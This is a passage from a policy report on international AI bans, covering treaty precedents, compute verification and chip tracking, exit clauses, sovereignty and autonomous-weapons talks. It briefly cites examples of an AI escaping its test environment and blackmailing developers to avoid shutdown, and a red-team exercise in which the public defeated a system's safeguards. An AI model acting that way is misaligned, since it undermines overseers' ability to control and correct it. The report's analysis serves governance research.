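| Crops, Cartagena Protocol | A procedure for import decisions | Each importing country | Consent procedure excludes contained use | The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia | Trade rules still limited national bans |
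| Crops, EU opt-out | Central approval with national refusals | The EU, then each member | Separate rules for field trials | Not applicable | 17 countries sought exclusions |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Falling limits on production and consumption | The parties jointly, but each chooses what to cut | Laboratory exemption | No UN member today | Near-complete phase-out of CFCs |

The treaties with the clearest results controlled physical things that inspectors or instruments could measure. This does not prove that their design caused the success. Governments may have agreed to strict rules on CFCs because the problem was easier to solve.

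### How well each case fits AI

Some AI activities are much easier to detect than others. A very large training run, like a chemical plant, is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A finished model's abilities are harder to check, as with germs, because a data centre training a medical model looks the same as one training a model that can design a pathogen. AI has no equivalent of testing the air for CFCs. Police cameras are as visible as a field of maize, but passers-by cannot see whether the software is matching faces.

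Few companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Few companies can train the most capable AI models, too. But if training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, many more groups will be able to build today's best models within a few years. An AI treaty could therefore start with a few large companies to monitor, like the ozone treaty, and end up with thousands of small laboratories, like the biological weapons treaty.

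Common bans came easily when the banned products had little commercial value. The United States had already given up its offensive germ weapons in 1969 because it saw little military use for them, and no legitimate company sold them. CFCs were a real business, but they provided only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. A ban on AI models that help strangers make a pathogen would probably cost developers little, since few customers want that help. A strict limit on training would restrict their main product, so their home governments would have far more reason to stay out of a treaty. The crop exporters stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol, and three of them went to the WTO.

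Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals easier to accept, and the treaty encouraged companies to develop more substitutes. Developers may also be able to find a substitute for a chatbot that can give users dangerous information about viruses, but a large general-purpose model is much harder to replace because its abilities all come from the same training.

The cloning talks show that a substitute can also arrive too late to help negotiators. In 2006 and 2007, scientists in Japan found ways to turn ordinary mouse and human cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. This removed much of the reason for research cloning, only a year or two after the dispute over it had blocked a global ban on reproductive cloning. Diplomats could not have known that in 2005, but they could have put the ban they agreed on in one treaty and left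 research cloning to another. AI negotiators could likewise put a ban on pathogen models in one treaty and leave training limits to another.

AI differs most from the earlier cases in how fast it changes. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the chemical treaty and another four years bringing it into force. If AI talks took that long, any list of dangerous models in the first draft would be useless by the end. A purpose test stays useful longer, as the 1972 ban on germ weapons shows, but it is harder to verify than a numerical limit. The ozone treaty's adjustments are probably the best precedent for keeping such a limit up to date, although the chemistry of CFCs stayed the same while governments tightened the limits. With AI, more efficient training methods would keep weakening the limit between adjustments.

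## Checking, revising and leaving a common ban

To detect a breach of an AI treaty, inspectors would have to examine people's conduct if the treaty bans a use, a model's test results if it bans a capability, or a data centre if it bans research, because sampling the air would not reveal a breach.

### What inspectors would have to check

| Kind of ban | What inspectors examine | Who holds the evidence | How they could miss a breach | How they could wrongly allege one |
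| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use, such as live facial recognition | Logs, permits and complaints | The police force or company using the system | The force keeps no logs | A lawful search of old footage looks like live matching |
| Capability, such as help with pathogens | Test results | The developer | Testers receive a safer version than customers do | Testers mistake textbook biology for dangerous help |
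| Research, such as training above a set size | Chips, power use and training records | Data-centre owners and chip makers | The training runs on chips that nobody declared | A data centre serving customers looks like one training a model |

Bans on particular uses of AI are hard to check from abroad because suspected violators hold most of the evidence, and their victims may not know enough to complain. Inspectors would depend on court cases, journalists and whistleblowers, and these are much easier to find in some countries than in others.

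Under a capability ban, inspectors must also check that the developer sells the same model it submitted for testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats the authenticity of test results as a separate verification problem, alongside finding computers and checking that they are not being used for a large training run.

Testers can also run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this problem with a proposed US framework that requires a government agency to test advanced models but doesn't let it block their release. Developers may release a model if the agency misses its deadline. If the agency could test four models a year and developers submitted ten, six would go on sale without a finished test.

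Inspectors checking a research ban would usually start from each government's own declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear declarations are correct and complete. A declaration of three data centres is correct if all three are as described, and complete if there are no others.

Completeness is much harder to establish, as the chemical weapons inspectors found in Syria. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the IAEA as a model for AI because the agency uncovered undeclared nuclear sites in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. But Scher and colleagues point out that intelligence from member states helped it in both cases. An AI inspectorate would probably need the same help, and intelligence can be wrong. In 2003 the United States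 and Britain claimed that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, which UN inspectors had not found and which did not exist.

### From declared chips to monitored training

The draft agreement on superintelligence, which would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations, includes a detailed inspection plan. Suppose France joined, and a company there ran an existing chatbot on 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The checks would work roughly as follows:

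1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, France gives the treaty's technical body a register of the chips, including their location and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. Monitors track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval, and broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.
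3. Inspectors check that the chips are only running permitted work. They may use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the work that the company reports. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the company must switch them off.
4. If the company wants to train a new model with more than 10²² operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must first approve the run. The technical body can examine the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.
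5. If another country suspects that France has a secret site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council agrees, France must grant access within 24 hours.

The monitoring in the third step has to be continuous. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in under six days, so the company could break the limit between two monthly visits.

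Hidden chips are the plan's main weakness. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Yet 100 chips, which cost about $3 million in 2025, could reach the prohibited limit in just under four months. The draft therefore also relies on whistleblowers and obliges parties to offer them asylum.

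The challenge inspections are seriously flawed because they require consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the draft forbids parties to interfere with each other's satellites, but neither country could insist on entering a suspicious building in the other.

### Which parts exist today

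No international body has a register of AI chips or a right to inspect them. Checking where chips are is the most advanced part of the chain. Nvidia's location software was optional when the company first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. By December 2026, Nvidia had announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location tool so that the US Commerce Department could audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

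One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours this method. It concludes that the system would be affordable but have significant shortcomings, and that inspectors would have to follow up its leads in person. It also recommends that a trusted third party run the servers. This would matter even more in a treaty, because China would be unlikely to trust an American chip maker's claims about American chips.

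The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman that the company could implement them. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill accepts "periodic" audits as one way to comply. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first, so a treaty would need random or short-notice visits.

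Methods for checking what chips are doing are less developed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system on a single rack of chips, which monitors network traffic and repeats computations to check the operator's claims. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools and publishes its results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the tools' success because they develop them, and a single rack is much smaller than a large data centre. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that secure monitoring built into chips was two to five years away, so a treaty signed now would need human inspectors on site.

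In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, so they evidently did not think the tools were ready (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes the available methods as varying in maturity. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), but a channel for reporting incidents does not let either side inspect the other.

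### When the same words mean different things

Governments can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it broke the ban. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work. Two armies could both claim to comply even if one had an officer approve every strike and the other had an officer approve a list of targets in the morning and left the rest to software.

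Numerical limits need interpretation too. The draft agreement limits a training run to 10²⁴ operations and any later training of the same model to 10²³. A developer could train a model with 9.5 × 10²³ operations and then refine it with another 9 × 10²². Each run would be within its own limit, but the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁴. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill published by Representative Trahan's office, adds later training to the original run when it applies its own, much higher threshold. If one government counted this way and another counted each run separately, they would disagree about whether the developer had breached the agreement.

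If each party interprets the treaty for itself, the developer's own government decides what it means, and no one can overrule that government. Disputes then tend to remain unresolved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recounts that the United States and Russia have accused each other of violating the biological weapons treaty.

A conference of the parties would have more authority because every government takes part. But if it needs consensus, the accused government can block a ruling, and if it votes, governments may side with their allies. It might also meet only once a year, long after the developer had released the model.

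An expert body could answer much faster, even before training starts. In the draft agreement, a division with a representative from each party would tell researchers which work is banned. The Executive Council would still decide whether a country had violated the treaty, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

A court would be the most independent of the four, and its published reasons would guide later cases. But states usually have to accept a court's jurisdiction first. Cases at the International Court of Justice also often take years, while the draft agreement gives an accused government five days to explain itself.

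Experts are probably the best people to decide how to count operations, because that dispute is technical. Judges have more practice in answering questions about rights, such as whether cameras in a railway station amount to mass surveillance.

### Keeping a limit accurate

Even a clear limit on training goes out of date as methods improve, and scheduled reviews are too slow to keep up. The draft agreement provides for a review conference every three years. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, an unchanged limit would be 27 times too loose after three years. Reviews may also change little. Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold one every five years but have never amended the treaty.

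The draft therefore also has adjustable thresholds. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The technical body can also test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits are still low enough.

A fixed expiry date is the simplest mechanism, and it forces governments to reconsider a ban that may have been a mistake. It suits a ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, where better evidence about the harm might change people's minds. But Finke warns that if a limit on training has an expiry date, developers who expect it to lapse will spend the remaining time preparing to expand.

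Leaving the decision to experts is more flexible, but they may weigh the risks differently from the governments that have to obey them. This matters most in decisions about relaxing a ban. Experts can calculate how far to lower a limit to offset better training methods, but to raise it they must judge that more capable AI has become safe to build.

### Finke's proposal for ending a ban

Finke examined the exit terms of eight arms-control and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and the Montreal Protocol as one. None specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mostly deal with countries that want to leave before then.

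He then considers how an AI treaty might relax its limits, assuming a cap on training computation signed by China and the members of NATO. He judges each possible condition by four criteria, which he tentatively ranks in this order:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real risk, even when people try to manipulate it
- preservation of sovereignty, or how much freedom countries keep to change course
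- verifiability, or how clearly everyone can tell that the condition holds
- precedent, or how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
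| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings come from Finke's judgement rather than a model. Some look generous, such as the high verifiability rating for "no AI-related incidents". Finke himself notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the ban could deliberately cause an incident.

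Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, gets a high rating for accuracy, but it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours. None of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when the challenge was opened to everyone, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty's members had accepted the first test as proof of safety, they would have relaxed the limit too soon.

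Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI that escapes control. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea of postponing details from the ozone convention, but he would put the restrictions in place first and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

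A government that wanted the limit to end could exploit this arrangement by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of parties could be enough to move to the next phase. That would prevent one country from blocking a decision, but countries outside the group might be reluctant to sign.

Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. A party that gave notice when construction began could therefore resume larger training runs by the time the outside country was ready. Roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice.

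This reasoning depends on the size of the limit. Finke assumes a limit that would take a whole leading data centre to reach. Under the draft agreement's much lower limit, an outsider would need only a couple of thousand chips, which it could probably install in much less than four months. By Finke's logic, the notice period would have to be shorter. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

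### Whether easy exit makes a treaty worthless

People who think a common ban should be hard to leave can cite the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. It let either side withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002 because it wanted to build more defences. If a country can leave whenever a limit becomes inconvenient, its rivals have less reason to accept the same limit.

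Defenders of exit clauses reply that governments won't join a treaty without one and rarely use it. The evidence for the second point is fairly good. According to Finke, no country has left the biological weapons or ozone treaties, and only North Korea has used the NPT's exit clause. But countries have little reason to leave a treaty that places few burdens on them, and the United States has used the Paris climate agreement's exit clause twice.

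Making exit difficult does not guarantee compliance either. The Soviet Union stayed in the biological weapons treaty while secretly violating it. By September 2025, only 57 of the Paris agreement's 194 parties had submitted the climate plans due that February. A country that withdraws openly at least gives the others some warning. Even if a treaty has no exit clause, a government might claim that a fundamental change of circumstances has released it, a ground the Vienna Convention allows in narrow cases. Finke thinks this ground might apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the parties.

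An easy exit is most dangerous when one departure could cause irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues would therefore require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its larger chip clusters under supervision. A country that leaves because it fears a rival is unlikely to comply, so the rule depends heavily on the threat of sanctions or attack. They also suggest switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. A ban on scoring citizens needs no such measures, because a country that leaves would mostly harm its own people.

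### What national discretion avoids

If each country decides what to ban, nobody has to negotiate international inspections, a shared interpretation or an exit clause. A parliament can also correct a bad definition without asking other governments. These advantages matter for facial recognition, where the people being filmed can go to their own courts.

National bans still need checking, but more than half of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted specify no way to detect a breach. A government may announce a ban on dangerous training and quietly exempt a military laboratory. Other countries would have no right to know about the exemption, even if the laboratory's work put them at risk.

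If a government openly permits such training, it has no breach to hide, but its neighbours face the same danger. They cannot consult a register or demand an inspection, so they have to rely on what the government tells them and what their own spies find. A common ban without inspectors would leave them only slightly better off, because they could call the project a violation but would still have to discover it themselves.

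## Sovereignty, legitimacy and what governments accept

A parliament that joins a common ban gives up part of its power to reverse that decision later. Some people object to this even when they support the ban, because they think those who live under a rule should be able to repeal it.

### The case for deciding at home

Suppose Spain ratifies a treaty with ten AI bans, including one on live facial recognition. A few years later, a party wins an election after promising to let the police use it. The new government cannot repeal that one ban. It can ask the other countries for an amendment, break the treaty, or withdraw and lose the benefit of the other nine bans. Parliaments also have little influence over the treaty's text, because diplomats usually negotiate in private and legislators then vote on the result as a whole.

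Societies also differ in the risks they will accept. A medical chatbot that misses one serious illness in ten might be unacceptable in a city full of doctors, but welcome in a district where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away. A common ban based on the city's standards would harm patients in the district.

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe, handles such differences by allowing governments a "margin of appreciation", or some latitude in deciding how far to restrict a right. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a publisher complained that English courts had ordered the destruction of a schoolbook with frank advice about sex, although the book circulated in much of Europe. The judges found no common European view of morals and held that national authorities were better placed than they were to decide.

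The margin is narrower when European countries largely agree or when a measure intrudes deeply on private life. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the court ruled against Britain for keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people it had never convicted. It held that a state pioneering a new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), it ruled against Russia after Moscow police used facial recognition to find a man who had travelled on the underground with a cardboard figure of an activist.

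The doctrine therefore lets a government decide that its police need cameras, but judges from other countries can still find that it used them unlawfully. No court has this role worldwide, so a global treaty that gave every government the same latitude would leave many people without the international court review that limits it in Europe.

### The claim of people abroad

Self-government is a much weaker argument for national discretion when the people at risk cannot vote in the country that decides. If one country's parliament permits the release of a model that helps people make pathogens, its voters can reverse the decision at the next election, but people in the other countries that an epidemic would reach have no vote. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at a summit on AI safety in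 Barbados in November 2026 that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it.

International law already recognises a version of this claim. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian metalworks damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another, but it required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. A country hit by an epidemic would have to trace the pathogen to an attacker and then prove that a particular model had helped. Compensation at that point would do little for the victims, whereas a treaty gives foreigners a say before the harm occurs.

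Lawyers also argue that joining a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty. In 1923, Germany claimed that its neutrality entitled it to close the Kiel Canal to a ship carrying arms to Poland, although it had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that the right to make such promises is part of sovereignty. This answers the objection that treaties are incompatible with sovereignty, but not the complaint of voters bound by a promise an earlier government made.

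A country's claim to be heard about an AI product that affects it does not amount to a right to decide whether the product is allowed. If every affected country had a veto, hardly any product would reach the market. The claim is strongest for severe harms that people abroad cannot prevent with their own laws.

### Who writes the common rules

A treaty gives foreigners a say only if their governments help to write it. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. Schwab and colleagues point out that none came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

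The Council of Europe is a regional organisation and had no duty to invite every country to the talks. Once the convention is in force, a country that did not take part in the talks can join only by invitation, and every party must agree to the invitation. Kenya, for example, would need the consent of every party to join a convention it had no part in writing.

Kenya would lose little control over what it prohibits or permits by joining the convention, because the convention leaves bans to each party. If the list of bans in the June 2022 draft had survived, Kenya would also have had to accept other countries' judgement about which uses of AI are intolerable. A common list therefore needs wider participation than a convention that lets each party choose.

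Some of the absent countries had something to contribute. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. They also cite Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, who document how international AI talks sideline the priorities of poorer countries. Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most practical remedy, which supports keeping some national discretion.

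National discretion does not give small countries full control, however. They regulate models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax, and may end up with whatever a large market requires. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to EU rules. Schwab and colleagues report one view that a company can give European customers extra paperwork and sell the same model elsewhere without it. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, so everyone gets the European version because making separate ones costs too much. If the second view is right, some rules that Europeans wrote already affect Nigerians, who might gain influence through a treaty.

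### Bans that protect a lead

Countries without leading AI companies also worry that a uniform ban could preserve the advantage of those that already have the technology. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does this openly by letting the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other parties promise not to acquire any. India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory.

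A limit on training could have a similar effect. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, a company that had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations before the treaty could keep selling it, while a newcomer in Brazil could train one with only a hundredth as much computation. The draft would also restrict research on better training methods that might close this gap, and let the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, control later changes to the limit.

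The worry is much weaker for a ban on releasing models that help make pathogens. Brazil would give up very little by accepting one, and the American and Chinese companies would have to comply too.

Poorer countries often care as much about getting access to AI as about restraining it. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. She also said participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Negotiators could offer similar access to countries that accept common bans, much as the ozone treaty offered poorer countries money and extra time to comply.

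### What governments have signed and what they have said

Most of what governments have offered on common AI bans consists of speeches and non-binding texts.

The United States firmly opposes central control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump repeated the position a year later, when he attacked a "globalist scheme". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he also brought together top AI executives that month, and that they signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

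A government that opposes a global regulator may still accept some common bans. In his speech to the UN in September 2025, Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons treaty, using an AI system to verify compliance. After meeting President Xi in November 2026, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an agreement to keep humans in military decisions, but Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements from the talks, so neither country has a text it could use to show that the other has broken the agreement.

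China has put more in writing, but mostly as principles. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that companies should respect the sovereignty and laws of the foreign countries they supply with AI. These principles are compatible with national discretion, because a government that censors chatbots can cite them as easily as one that protects free speech. China has also called for a world AI cooperation organisation, so it objects less than the United States to international institutions as such.

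The EU has accepted binding common bans, but only among its own members. The 21 leaders' call for mandatory testing, which the European Commission joined, is not binding.

The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres wants a framework within a year, starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Speaking to the Security Council the next day, he called for common baselines and evaluation methods for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was more specific about military AI, saying that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons and that states should urgently negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the one-year deadline.

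Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has called for red lines on AI, addressing his appeal to countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Appealing to the countries that host AI companies makes sense because they can stop a release. But relying on them would leave most of the world waiting for a few governments to agree, and Guterres has put more emphasis on giving every country a voice.

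Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026, a loose written commitment to outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's report on the Call. Without the two leading AI countries, the Call cannot serve as a common ban, although it does commit OpenAI and Anthropic.

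| Government | Binding common bans on AI | Written but non-binding | Reported remarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | None | Signed the Council of Europe's convention but has not ratified it | Rejects global control; wants "joint guardrails" with China |
| China | None | Principles stressing equal rights and sovereignty | Wants AI under human control |
| EU | Article 5 of the AI Act, for its members | The Commission joined the 21 leaders' call for testing | Not included here |
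| Barbados | None | Hosted the summit that issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly on investment in poorer countries | Wants each country to use AI on its own terms, with advanced AI under human control |

Developing countries do not all favour national discretion. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven states that led the push for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and Pakistan has wanted a ban since 2013.

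### Autonomous weapons as a test

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. These talks are the best available test of what governments will accept, because all the leading military powers take part and the proposals would restrict weapons they want to build.

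Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly favour banning some systems and regulating the rest. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For other systems, it would limit the targets, the area and the duration of use. A drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own would be illegal, while a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles could remain legal under human supervision.

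The United States preferred voluntary norms at the November 2026 conference, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel as another opponent of binding rules. Relying on existing law leaves much of the decision to each country. Governments review their own new weapons for legality, usually in secret, and two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

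China has taken a position between the two camps. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose listed features included being impossible to stop once launched and killing indiscriminately. Few generals want a weapon like that, so if the ban applied only to weapons with every feature on the list, armies would give up almost nothing.

The expert group that did the preparatory work had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus", without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. But campaigners complained that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being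 finalised*.

Support for a treaty was already broad. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. During the November conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were parties, they would have had well over the two-thirds majority that the ozone treaty requires for adjusting its limits. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

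Seven states, including Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the week. Some of the changes took place in closed meetings. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
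| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument", including "prohibitions and restrictions" |
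| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

According to Løvold, Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority could only keep weakening the text or leave without an agreement. Negotiators weakened the clause on bans in the Council of Europe's convention in a similar way, even though far fewer countries took part in those talks.

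Under the final decision, the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts now have a text to develop instead of a general topic, but Russia and the United States can still block a binding result in 2028.

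Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in war, though not widely. If their use becomes widespread before 2028, negotiators will be trying to ban weapons that armies already depend on.

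A consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the same convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China later joined the ban. But those lasers mattered much less to military planners than autonomous drones do now.

Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere. In 1997, after the CCW had failed to ban anti-personnel mines, willing governments wrote a separate treaty banning them, and more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty still discouraged the use and sale of mines. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Such a ban can apparently survive for decades without the great powers but still lose members when one of those powers becomes a direct threat.

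Autonomous weapons are a harder case than most AI red lines because armies want them. The failure in Geneva to agree on a ban on these weapons is therefore weak evidence against a ban on pathogen models, but stronger evidence against negotiating any AI ban under a rule that lets one government block the talks.

### Whether rivals can accept binding limits

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) describes current calls for an international agreement on AI and bioweapons as "disconnected from reality". He thinks agreement requires rivals to see the same danger and accept that they must address it together. Leaders who had lived through the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis shared a fear of nuclear war. In his view, China is concerned about AI but seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear.

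Lewis also suspects that China might enter negotiations to slow down the United States. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. This is a good reason to examine any proposed definition closely, whichever country proposes it. An American proposal to limit the total number of AI chips a country may own, for example, would be very different if it exempted chips already installed.

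Other sceptics emphasise US domestic politics and the weakness of international institutions. Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He would focus instead on how countries use AI models. The British think tank Chatham House, also cited in their study, expects meaningful coordination only after a cross-border crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it.

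The nuclear precedent partly supports this view. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had negotiated for years without success before the Cuban missile crisis, then signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests ten months after it, in August 1963. But the crisis passed without a nuclear war. Waiting for a similar scare from AI is a poor plan if the first serious accident could kill millions of people. Governments that had already drafted a treaty could act faster after a smaller accident.

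International lawyers are more optimistic. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgent, given technology leaders' warnings about it. In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, argued that governments come to obey international rules by repeatedly dealing with each other, arguing over what the rules mean and building them into domestic law. Once a ban is part of a country's criminal code, officials have careers built on enforcing it and courts have precedents to follow, so a president who changes their mind about the ban can't easily abandon it.

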